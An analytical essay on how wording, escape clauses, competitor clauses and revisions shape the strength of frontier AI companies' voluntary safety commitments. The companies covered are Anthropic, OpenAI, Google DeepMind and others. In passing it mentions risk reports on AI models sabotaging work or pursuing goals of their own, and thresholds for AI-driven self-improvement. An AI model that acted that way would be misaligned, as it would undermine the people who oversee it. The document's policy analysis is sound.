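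In the model's low-risk zone, "collectively best" means best for the developers, because a disaster destroys only the gains of the developer that caused it. If a disaster also harmed the public, recklessness would do society more harm than good at a lower level of risk, and the freedom to refuse a pledge would look much less attractive. According to InfoCom, Amodei welcomed the White House accord but argued that a single company's retreat from its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public. If he is right, a scheme that leaves honest refusers alone protects the public only if no company refuses.

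## How wording sets the strength of a promise

None of these promises creates a legal duty, so the strength of their obligation depends on their wording. One way to rank the wordings is by what the company could say in its defense if the promised thing did not happen.

### A scale for promises without legal force

The clauses in the table come from four documents: the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which contains the July 2023 commitments; the Seoul text from the UK and Republic of Korea governments; the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July 2026; and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

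| Wording, weakest first | A real clause | What the company can reply if it did not happen |
|---|---|---|
| "Developers should" | Anthropic: a frontier developer "should make a strong argument" that its models will not enable certain catastrophes | We gave the industry advice and never said we would follow it alone |
| "We aspire to" | Anthropic: "We aspire to advance" those recommendations | We still hope to |
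| "We intend to", "we expect to" | Seoul: processes that companies "intend to follow" when a model is too risky | We meant to, but our plans changed |
| "We will strive to", "we will work toward" | White House: "Work toward information sharing" | We tried |
| "We will", "we commit to" | Anthropic: "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months" | We did do it, or the words meant something else |
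| "We will not" | OpenAI: "We won't deploy these very capable models" until safeguards are ready | The same, but with less room for argument |

Effort ranks above intention because a company can change its intentions at any time, but it breaks a promise to strive if it never tries. "We will" and "we will not" are equally firm, and a refusal ranks higher only because it is easier to judge. A company that promised to build something without naming a date can say "not yet" for years, whereas a single release breaks a promise not to release.

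The strength of a promise depends on the verb closest to the company's own conduct, which is often not the most prominent one. In the July 2023 text, companies "commit to advancing" research on testing and "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". Any company with a few safety researchers could claim to have done both. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an organisation that tests frontier models, found that three companies' policies all "express intentions to explore" ways of holding the companies to account, such as outside oversight. This wording allows a company to go a long time without any such oversight.

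Qualifiers also weaken a promise. "We will do this as appropriate" is closer to "we intend to" than to "we will", because the company normally decides what is appropriate.

### The White House text of July 2023

The seven companies made eight commitments:

1. to have their own staff and outsiders attack their models to find flaws;
2. to work toward sharing information about risks with one another and with governments;
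3. to invest in protecting unreleased model weights;
4. to give outsiders incentives to find and report flaws;
5. to develop ways for users to tell whether audio or images come from an AI system;
6. to report publicly on what their models can and cannot do;
7. to prioritise research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. to develop AI that helps with society's greatest challenges.

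The promise to report publicly is among the firmest. Companies "commit to publish reports" for all significant new public releases that the text covers, so anyone can notice if a report is missing. Each report should include the safety tests, the model's main limitations, its effects on fairness and the results of attempts to attack it.

The information-sharing commitment is worded more loosely. Its only definite step is to "establish or join a forum or mechanism", and Ee and O'Brien note that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum within five days. A company could keep this promise without telling a rival about a dangerous finding. The eighth commitment is weaker still, since companies only "agree to support" work on problems such as cancer and climate change, which most of them already wanted to do.

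Ee and O'Brien also found that the companies promised to test their models but did not say how the results would affect the decision to release them. Changing the verbs in the commitments would not fix this. A company could find a serious danger, report it and release the model while still keeping all eight commitments.

Commitments about particular models cover only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text gives GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier, so the commitments did not cover any model already on the market. "Current" could mean July 2023 or the date of each later release. If it means the release date, a company that always trails the leaders will never have a covered model.

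The text states the duration in weaker language than most of the commitments. Companies "intend" the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force. A company that withdrew early would therefore have changed its intention, which is a much smaller fault than breaking a promise to stay. The text also does not specify which country's regulations would count.

A second round of companies accepted a revised version in September 2023, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023). It covers models more powerful than the best one the company itself has produced. This made the text stricter for companies behind the leaders, which might never have built anything the July version covered. Other edits loosened it. Companies now had to pay attention to the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and information sharing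 had to be consistent with "contractual obligations" as well as with the law. A company could therefore avoid sharing information by signing a contract that forbids it.

The Biden administration's fact sheet described the July promises more strongly than the companies had made them, so someone who read only the fact sheet could wrongly accuse a company of breaking its promises. In the fact sheet, which AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) reproduces, the companies "commit to sharing information across the industry", without the commitments' qualifier "work toward". The fact sheet also says they will test their systems "before their release", but the testing commitment sets no time. It says model weights will be released "only when intended", but the companies promised only to store the weights securely enough "to reduce the risk of unsanctioned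 release".

### The Seoul commitments, clause by clause

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute now counts 20 organisations that have agreed to the Seoul text, four more than in May 2024. In the opening sentence they "undertake" to develop and deploy their models responsibly, "in accordance with the following voluntary commitments", so "voluntary" applies to everything that follows. It signals that nobody had to sign and nobody meant to create a legal duty. It does not weaken the individual clauses as promises, since a person who freely promises to repay a friend has still made a promise.

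The opening also repeats the eight White House commitments almost word for word, calling them "current best practices" that the companies affirm their commitment to implement. The eight numbered clauses that follow all come under the words "They will".

| Clause | What companies will do | Words that soften it |
|---|---|---|
| I | Assess risks before deployment, and before and during training | Training only "as appropriate"; they "should" consider outside evaluations, again "as appropriate" |
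| II | Set thresholds for intolerable risk and check whether a model has breached them | Government input "as appropriate"; explanations and examples "should" accompany the thresholds |
| III | Describe how they will choose and apply safeguards | The duty is to describe |
| IV | Set out what happens when a model reaches a threshold and, "in the extreme", not develop or deploy it | "Intend to follow"; "if they assess" |
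| V | Keep investing in their ability to do all this | No amount; they "take into account" standards and best practice |
| VI | Adhere to clauses I to V and assign people and resources | Resources need only be "sufficient" |
| VII | Be open with the public about implementation | Exceptions for information that would increase risk or is commercially sensitive |
| VIII | Explain how outsiders take part in assessing risks and adherence | "If at all" |

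"As appropriate" occurs four times, and clause I shows how much its position matters. Companies will assess risks before deploying a model and, "as appropriate, before and during training". The qualifier applies only to training, so a company that releases a model without any assessment has clearly broken the commitment, while one that trains for months without an assessment can reply that none was appropriate. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) considers what companies should tell their governments at that stage, which the clause's wording leaves open.

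Because clause VIII includes the words "if at all", a company that involves no outsiders can satisfy the clause by admitting that it involves none. The admission is still useful, because it is public and a journalist can ask about it.

The phrase "intend to follow" weakens the promise most. Under clause IV, a company will publish the processes it intends to follow if a model's risks reach the thresholds. Read literally, this makes publishing the processes a firm duty but following them only an intention. Clause VI does not clearly fix this, because it requires companies to adhere to the earlier clauses, and clause IV mainly requires them to publish a process. However, clause VIII refers to the companies' "adherence to that framework", which would make little sense if nobody expected them to adhere to it. The more natural reading is that companies must follow their processes, but a company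 in difficulty could defend the literal one.

The strongest promise comes at the end of clause IV, where the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot apply safeguards that keep its risks below the thresholds. This is the only place in the text where "commit" appears as a verb. To show that a company had broken this promise, an outsider would have to establish that the model's risk exceeded a threshold and that no safeguard could have brought it down. But the company sets the threshold, measures the risk and judges which safeguards would work. If it chose a threshold that no model is likely to reach, the promise would probably never restrict the company, despite the firm wording.

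The word "cannot" also limits when the extreme case applies. A company that has not yet built the necessary safeguards but believes it could falls under the milder rule just before, which lets it continue if it assesses that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold.

The promise still has some substance. The companies also agreed that thresholds should come with an explanation and specific examples, and that it "should be possible to assess" whether a model has breached them. These provisions only say "should", but a company that follows them gives critics a standard to judge it by. The company then has less freedom than it had before publishing the threshold, at least until it publishes a new one.

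### Anthropic's three labels

Most company frameworks mix firm and soft language and leave readers to sort it. Since version 3.0, of February 2026, Anthropic has done much of the sorting itself. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had previously framed all its commitments as unilateral, with an escape clause in a footnote. Its current policy puts its statements into three main groups:

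- Commitments that do not depend on what rivals do. Anthropic will maintain or improve its existing protections against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons, publish regular Risk Reports on the dangers of its models, share the unredacted versions with at least 200 employees, and commission an outside review of its main procedures about once a year.
- Public goals, which appear in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap. They "are not hard commitments", but Anthropic will "openly grade" its progress. It will also "strive to avoid" lowering a goal simply because it cannot reach it.
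- Recommendations to the whole industry. One is to protect the weights of certain very capable models to roughly level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, which means against theft by states. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

An appendix adds a few promises that depend on what rivals do. The practice of labelling began before version 3.0. In October 2024, the company published "non-binding descriptions" of planned safeguards, according to the update notes in Anthropic (2026).

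The borders between the groups are not always clear. Anthropic describes its plans as a company as those it "expect[s] to achieve" whatever others do, and "expect" is a word for forecasts. Yet the policy's table of these plans lists, under the words "We will", the completion of "moonshot" security projects by the point at which AI can automate AI research. According to a footnote, the table is an overview of commitments from elsewhere in the policy and its "associated artifacts". But the moonshot projects are also a Roadmap goal, and Roadmap goals are not hard commitments. Williams and Freund resolve the conflict by reading the sentence as a commitment to pursue the goals. On that reading, "we will achieve" means "we will strive to achieve", which is not how most readers would understand it.

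Some promises with the firmest verbs still let the company choose between two actions. When a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic will keep its practice in line with the description "or track and report noteworthy changes". It can therefore change a safeguard without breaking its word, provided that it reports the change. As a promise to disclose changes, the commitment is quite strong.

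In April 2026 Anthropic added that it remains free to pause development even where the policy does not require it, and that it "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. The sentence corrected a possible misreading, but it belongs near the bottom of the scale because every company is free to pause.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Throughout the summer of 2026, OpenAI applied the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework (version 2), which has no labels like Anthropic's. In the introduction, OpenAI writes that it "won't deploy" very capable models until it has built sufficient safeguards. Two pages later it writes "We do not deploy", which describes present practice, so the company could later change that practice and still say the statement was accurate when written. OpenAI's leaders can also approve or reject the recommendations of the internal group that oversees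 the framework.

A halt to development is OpenAI's most drastic measure, and its status is the least certain. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI should "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The wording is imperative, but it appears in a column headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", and people may depart from guidelines. Read literally, the halt ends once OpenAI has specified the safeguards and controls on paper, although another passage requires safeguards during development.

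In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in a coming model, Astra. By 1 September, it had concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold, the first to do so. In between, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks, kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold and suspended a significant number of research tasks involving Astra until they could meet a tougher security standard. Whether this counts as halting further development depends on whether the phrase means all work on the model or only the risky part. OpenAI never specified which, and by then it was rewriting the framework.

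OpenAI and Anthropic both separate their voluntary promises from their legal duties. OpenAI put its legal duties into a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, and OpenAI (2026) described the older document as including practices that go beyond current law. Anthropic also covers legal requirements in separate documents, but only Anthropic divides the voluntary part by how firmly it means each statement.

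Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, begins more modestly than either, describing itself as a set of protocols that "aims to address severe risks". On the company's website, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* says the same protocols "ensure" that its models remain reliable, thoroughly tested and aligned with human values. "Aims to" expresses an effort or intention, while "ensure" would be a guarantee. As with the White House fact sheet, the summary is stronger than the document, and the company would presumably rely on the document in a dispute. A newsletter analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judges the update an improvement overall, partly because of a stricter security standard, but finds the new governance section thin and the framework still dependent on the company's internal judgment.

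### Whether labels make the remaining promises more believable

In a hypothetical example, a company has made ten promises, all beginning "we will". It would keep six even if it had not promised to. It would keep two more only because breaking its word would be embarrassing, and it would break the last two however they were worded. Outsiders cannot tell which promises are which, so they give each one about an 80% chance of being kept.

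If the company now relabels the two hopeless promises as goals, outsiders can rely fully on the remaining eight, and the company behaves exactly as before. The only change is that it is more honest. If it also relabels the two promises it was keeping only to avoid embarrassment, outsiders can rely fully on the remaining six, but the company does less for safety than it used to. The remaining promises become more believable in both cases, so outsiders cannot tell from their credibility whether the relabeling added honesty or removed pressure. That depends on whether the company would have kept the promises it downgraded.

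Williams and Freund give evidence both for and against calling the promises Anthropic downgraded hopeless. The main ones were level 4 security and its earlier promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. They already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, which would make that promise hopeless. They also argue that retaining it would have given the company a perverse incentive to play down how much risk its models added. Yet they believe the promise made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to the company's reputation, and a promise with that effect is not hopeless. On security, they report that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, considers standards such as level 5 impossible at present, but this is weak evidence about level 4. Williams and Freund came to view the rewrite more favourably, and concluded that honesty about constraints is better than commitments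 a company will not follow.

Anthropic's wording is firmest about protections it already has and procedures it controls, and softest where it might lose its place among the leaders by acting alone. This pattern does not show whether Anthropic is sincere, because a company interested only in goodwill would draft its policy the same way as a sincere company that feared being overtaken by careless rivals, which is the reason Anthropic gives.

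The easy promises that Anthropic left out are more telling. Williams and Freund suggest that it could have committed to a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals, or to getting its board's approval before releasing models above a certain capability. Neither would have put it far behind a rival, so competition is a poor excuse for leaving them out. Companies across the industry seem to have room to promise more. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored twelve companies' frameworks, calculated that a company adopting every leading practice of its peers would score 54%, three times the median.

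Labels such as "commitment" are supposed to build trust, but they also work only if readers trust the company using them. Some readers had taken Anthropic's old pause promise as binding, and Williams and Freund write that the company failed to correct them. Those readers now have a reason to doubt the word "commitment" wherever Anthropic uses it. Anthropic can win back some of this trust by publishing goals and grading itself honestly on them. In April 2026, less than six weeks after version 3.0, it reported that it had met two Roadmap goals by launching the moonshot projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. It then replaced the launch goal with more detailed ones. Since Anthropic met the two goals so quickly, the work was probably well advanced when it published them. Reporting a missed goal just as openly would be much better evidence that it grades itself honestly.

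The labels add the most credibility to the promise to publish Risk Reports, because it has a deadline and outsiders can see whether Anthropic meets it. Keeping that promise could also embarrass the company, which has said it will acknowledge when it thinks a model poses significant risks in absolute terms. The labels add the least to the promise to maintain existing protections, which was already believable because Anthropic had paid for most of them. They may also affect other companies' promises. Many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's policy, and Williams and Freund worry that some will copy the softer wording without the reports.

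## Conditions, escape clauses and the power to rewrite

A company can do what it once promised not to do without openly breaking the promise. The condition that triggers the promise may not be met, an escape clause may release the company, or the company may amend the text before it acts.

Suppose a company has promised not to release any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon until the company has built a certain safeguard. If the company tests a new model and finds that it lacks this ability, the promise doesn't restrict its release. If the model has the ability but a rival has already released a similar one without the safeguard, an escape clause may let the company release its own. If no clause applies, the board can raise the capability threshold above the model's level, and the company can release the model the next day.

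| Way out | What happens to the promise | Who normally decides | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmet condition | It stands, but nothing falls due | The company, from its own tests | A test result, if the company publishes one |
| Escape clause | It falls due, but the company is released | The company, from what it knows about rivals | Whatever the clause makes the company announce |
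| Amendment | A new promise replaces it | The company's board | Both texts, if the old one stays online |

In every row, the company makes the decision. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". Amending the policy gives the company the most freedom, but it is also the easiest for outsiders to see, because anyone can compare the old and new versions, whereas few people can check a test result.

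### How Anthropic's pause commitment changed

Anthropic built its original policy of September 2023 from if-then commitments, promises to take a stated measure if a model reaches a stated capability. It grouped the measures into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 added stricter protection against misuse and theft for more dangerous models. If Anthropic could not put a level's safeguards in place before a model needed them, it would pause.

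The 2023 text had a very narrow escape clause, which Williams and Freund, who write for the research centre GovAI, quote in a footnote. Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if "a clearly bad actor" was scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help to stop it. An ordinary commercial rival would probably not have qualified, even if it was very careless.

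The second version, of October 2024, made the clause much broader. It applied if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. The rival no longer had to be malicious, and no catastrophe had to be near. In a passage quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the total risk. To use the clause, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI, including its own, and "invest significantly" in persuading the US government to regulate.

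Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, removed the language that implied a pause. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, called this its biggest change. In *responsible scaling policy v3* (2026), he adds that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if rivals did not make similar ones. But he concedes that readers could easily get the impression that the company was binding itself "to the mast".

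A promise with an escape clause and a promise that depends on rivals have different starting points. As Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals fell short. It now begins with weaker ones and will add to them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The difference matters most when nobody knows what rivals are doing. In that case, the old text kept the company bound because it had no grounds for using the escape clause, while the new text gives it no grounds for thinking that the stronger promise applies.

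The rewrite also came as one condition was close to being triggered. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to produce an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed both the threshold and the obligation.

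Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 on the same day as the announcement, and version 3.0 requires regular reports on similar topics. The company was still doing much of the work, but it had given up the duty to show that it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

### The promises that depend on rivals

A competitor clause makes a promise depend on what rival developers do. The current policy puts three of them in its Appendix A.

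| Scenario | What Anthropic must know | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and deployment as needed until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or soon to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay as needed until it can |
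| General upleveling | There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still the current policy in November. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic is considering another update, meant to keep humans in control of how it develops frontier models.

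The two promises to delay are firmly worded, but there is a large gap between them. Neither applies if a careless rival is three months behind Anthropic, because Anthropic then has no clear lead and cannot claim that every competitor has strong safety measures. This is probably close to the actual situation, since Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

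Even when Anthropic is clearly ahead, its duty to delay can end before it has contained the risk, because each week of delay uses up a week of the lead. If, hypothetically, Anthropic were five months ahead and regarded any lead under two months as insignificant, the duty would expire after about three months.

Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies, and says it will then use its best judgment. Rivals keep many of their safeguards secret, so "strong evidence" about all of them is a demanding requirement.

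The wording of the three scenarios has not changed since Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), but their scope has. A "highly capable" model is one that crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research, and Anthropic has revised that threshold. Version 3.0 described it as compressing two years of AI progress into one. In April, Anthropic explained that this meant doubling the pace of progress in overall capabilities, not doubling researchers' productivity. That is harder to meet, because doubling productivity does not necessarily double the pace of progress. In July, Anthropic added that the threshold is not crossed if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if AI tools make that progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. Anthropic's reason is coherent, since it wants to catch the start of a self-reinforcing acceleration. But both clarifications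 make the promises in Appendix A apply later than they would have under the alternative reading.

Anthropic's August risk report assessed its models as of 15 July, a week after the July revision. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on access to private data, agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low but finds it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from Anthropic's private figures, where the threshold requires a doubling. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards "not crossed", but METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought that it had been. Because the experts disagree, whether the threshold counts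 as crossed depends a great deal on who decides.

On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had written that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. But the prospectus does not name the future models or give dates for them, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic "will imminently develop" one, as the first scenario requires. Even if it will, it does not have to delay unless it also has clear evidence about its competitors.

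At the end of the month Anthropic slowed down anyway. Besides delaying pretraining, it stopped the general release of new frontier models while its safety and security measures catch up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Amodei lists the company's steps as voluntary actions. Evidently, a company can pause without having committed to do so. But because Anthropic had made no such commitment, outsiders could not have predicted the pause, and they will have little to appeal to if it ends too early.

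### Anthropic's two arguments for the change

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger to the public depends on all developers collectively. If one developer pauses development to build safeguards while the rest continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer loses its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

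The argument rests on assumptions that could be wrong. A pause does less good if rivals continue at the same speed, and more if they were racing mainly because Anthropic was close behind. Its value also depends on whether it would persuade anyone. Williams and Freund think stopping would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and might have prompted action on the collective problem. They doubt that a published report calling the risk unacceptable would have the same effect if the company released the model anyway.

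The 2024 escape clause already covered careless rivals, so why did Anthropic need a rewrite? Williams and Freund point to the perverse incentive already mentioned, to play down how much risk its models added. This is a fair criticism of the old text, but the incentive remains, because Anthropic can still justify going ahead partly by comparing its risks with those that other developers create anyway. The new policy does make this argument harder to use. If the comparison plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board, must approve the risk report. The report must also compare the company's safeguards with its competitors' and describe what Anthropic has done to encourage regulation.

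The other argument is that a company has a reason not to declare that it has crossed a threshold if crossing it triggers a very costly safeguard or a pause. Anthropic reports that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. It also supported a laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Anthropic says it responded to this kind of doubt by applying the stricter safeguards as a precaution.

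Events since then give the argument some support. In February, when crossing a research threshold would have triggered a demanding duty, Anthropic declared that it had not been crossed. In November, Anthropic declared that a different and apparently higher threshold had been met, before any released model had reached it. Meeting that threshold triggered few obligations. But the models had improved enormously by then, and Anthropic was about to list its shares, which gave it legal reasons to tell investors about such things. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

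Even if the argument is right about incentives, Anthropic could have kept the duty and let someone else decide when the threshold was crossed. The company responds in its policy that no well-established organisations exist to review its risk reports. That response is weaker now than it was in February because METR has since carried out such a review, although Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from what METR published.

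Supporters and critics mostly agree that it was better to announce the change than to break the promise later, but they disagree about what Anthropic still owes. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: A Matter of Trust* (2026), Mowshowitz thanks the company for its honesty but argues that it broke promises people had relied on, and that this makes future cooperation harder, both with Anthropic and between companies and governments. In a second post, on the details, he writes that Anthropic can change the policy at any time, so its value depends on trust in the company. He advises readers to treat it as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

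The critic Nathan Calvin was still making this charge in October, when he included the abandoned commitments in a list of reasons to doubt the company, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). Amodei answered with a list of decisions that had been to Anthropic's disadvantage, such as very aggressive filters on biology and support for a California safety law. That is a reasonable defence of the company's character but a weaker defence of its promises. The promises matter mainly to readers who don't already trust Anthropic, and those readers have just seen it abandon the most important one.

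### Competitor clauses at other companies

Williams and Freund's fear that others would copy Anthropic's softer wording came rather late for competitor clauses, which had been spreading since 2024.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 attaches the most conditions to its escape clause. OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer produces a system with High or Critical capabilities and lacks comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, whereas Anthropic's 2024 clause also covered a rival that was only on track to do so. OpenAI must then judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The last condition is the most valuable because it limits how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards.

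Google DeepMind added a looser provision in version 3.0 of its framework, the predecessor of the current 3.1, that was not in version 2.0. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that it allowed the company to justify releasing a model by how much risk the model added relative to competitors' models. Version 3.0 gave no method for weighing safety against innovation.

Meta put the comparison into the threshold itself, which a model reaches only if it "would uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat. Once a rival's model can do the same, Meta's model no longer meets that condition. Google DeepMind also assesses its thresholds relative to models that are already widely available. A company using this design never has to invoke an escape clause or announce anything, because its commitment doesn't apply until the threshold is met. If two companies reach a dangerous capability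 at about the same time, each could cite the other's model as the reason its own falls below the threshold.

Such comparisons are reasonable to a degree, because withholding a model protects nobody if anyone can download an equally dangerous one. The situation is different if only a rival company has such a model. A second company selling the same capability may make it cheaper, add more ways around the safeguards and create another set of weights to steal.

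### How standards could fall together

If every company's commitments depend on what the others do, one company that lowers its safeguards may allow the rest to lower theirs. When companies know exactly what safeguards their rivals have, a company allowed only to match its weakest rival cannot fall below that rival's level. But companies are likely to misjudge one another, because they see a rival's failures more easily than its precautions, and safeguards can then fall further.

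In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, two companies' safeguards both score 80 on some scale. Each company is allowed to lower its safeguards to match the other's, and each underestimates the other's score by 5 points.

- Company A thinks B is at 75 and moves down to 75.
- B thinks A is at 70 and moves down to 70.
- A thinks B is at 65 and follows.

After three moves, A has lost 15 points even though neither company is reckless or has broken its promise, and nothing in the rules prevents further losses.

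OpenAI's condition that its safeguards stay "more protective" than a rival's can slow or stop this fall. If each company has to stay 2 points above its estimate of the other, A moves only to 77 and B to 74. If each has to stay at least 5 points above, neither moves. To prevent the fall, the margin has to be as large as the usual error, so the condition works only if a company knows its rivals' safeguards well or leaves a wide margin.

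Clauses that refer to rivals can also raise standards. Anthropic, for example, promises to adopt rivals' better safeguards if they cost about the same as its own. If several companies made this promise, one firm's improvement would spread to the others unless it was expensive.

Fixed thresholds would prevent the slide, but the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, argues that they could put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports. A company that holds back a model may lose customers to a less careful rival, leaving the public with the less safe product. The Forum speaks for companies that would benefit from flexibility, but the problem is real. It is a good reason to make a promise depend on what rivals do, but a much weaker reason to let the company that profits from an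 exception decide when it applies.

### Revisions that weakened promises

All these clauses matter less if a company can rewrite the text. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and record the differences in a change log, but it need not give advance notice. The trust cannot veto changes, although since April 2026 it has had the power to approve or reject the outside experts who review risk reports.

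Anthropic revised its policy three times in the 29 months before version 3.0, but four times in the 134 days after it.

Some recent changes made the policy stricter. For example, version 3.2 let the trust demand an external review, and version 3.4 requires the company to disclose that it has redacted something. Other changes made the policy less strict, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* documents similar revisions at xAI and Google DeepMind.

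| Revision | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, August 2025 | Outside teams test the safeguards | xAI "may" give outside teams unredacted versions of its publications |
| xAI, August 2025 | Notify law enforcement "immediately" | "May notify" |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | AI research speeds up substantially, "e.g. 2x", from 2020–2024 rates | It speeds up substantially from "historical rates" |
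| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | New tests and threat models "will" lead to an updated safety case | The company "may" update it if it considers this necessary |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Full evaluations every three months | Every six months |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Define the next safety level's tests before reaching the current level | Dropped |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Security standard excludes only the most sophisticated insiders working for a state | Excludes all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state |
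| Anthropic, July 2026 | All staff with regular clearance see unredacted risk reports | At least 200 employees do |

A company may simplify its public document while tightening its internal rules, so a weaker text does not prove weaker practice. Some of the old promises were also badly designed. Anthropic had missed its three-month deadline by three days, and it explained that the delay had produced better evaluations and that the longer interval would avoid rushed ones. This explanation is plausible, but a company that had simply found the deadline inconvenient would also give it.

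The timing of a change to a commitment is a better clue to a company's motives than the wording. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in the same month that it first applied the standard to a model, and it dropped the AI R&D-4 capability threshold when it could barely rule out that a model had reached it. Companies that wanted goodwill without sacrifice would loosen their promises in this way as the time to keep them approached. Timing is not a clean test, though, because an honest company also learns most about a safeguard when it has to build it, and might revise its promise then.

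### Making exit dearer

In the earlier worked example, a company escaped its promise by amending the text because that was easier than breaking the promise. Several designs could make amendment harder.

A notice period is the simplest limit on the power to withdraw from or rewrite a commitment. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a state to withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, but the state must give three months' notice and explain what the events are. The state still decides for itself whether the events justify withdrawal, but the other parties have time to respond. If Anthropic's policy had required 90 days' notice of changes, the old rules would have lasted until late May 2026, and any model that crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold before then would have needed the affirmative case those rules required.

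Companies should be able to tighten a rule at once, so the notice period should apply only to changes that loosen one. It is sometimes hard to tell which kind a change is. In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. Previously, a model had to give significant help to people such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing. Now it has to be able to stand in for one of a few world-leading specialists, which seems harder to meet and so loosens the rule. But the threshold also used to require a weapon far more destructive than COVID-19, and now a comparably destructive one is enough, which tightens the rule. A sensible default would be to treat any mixed change as a loosening.

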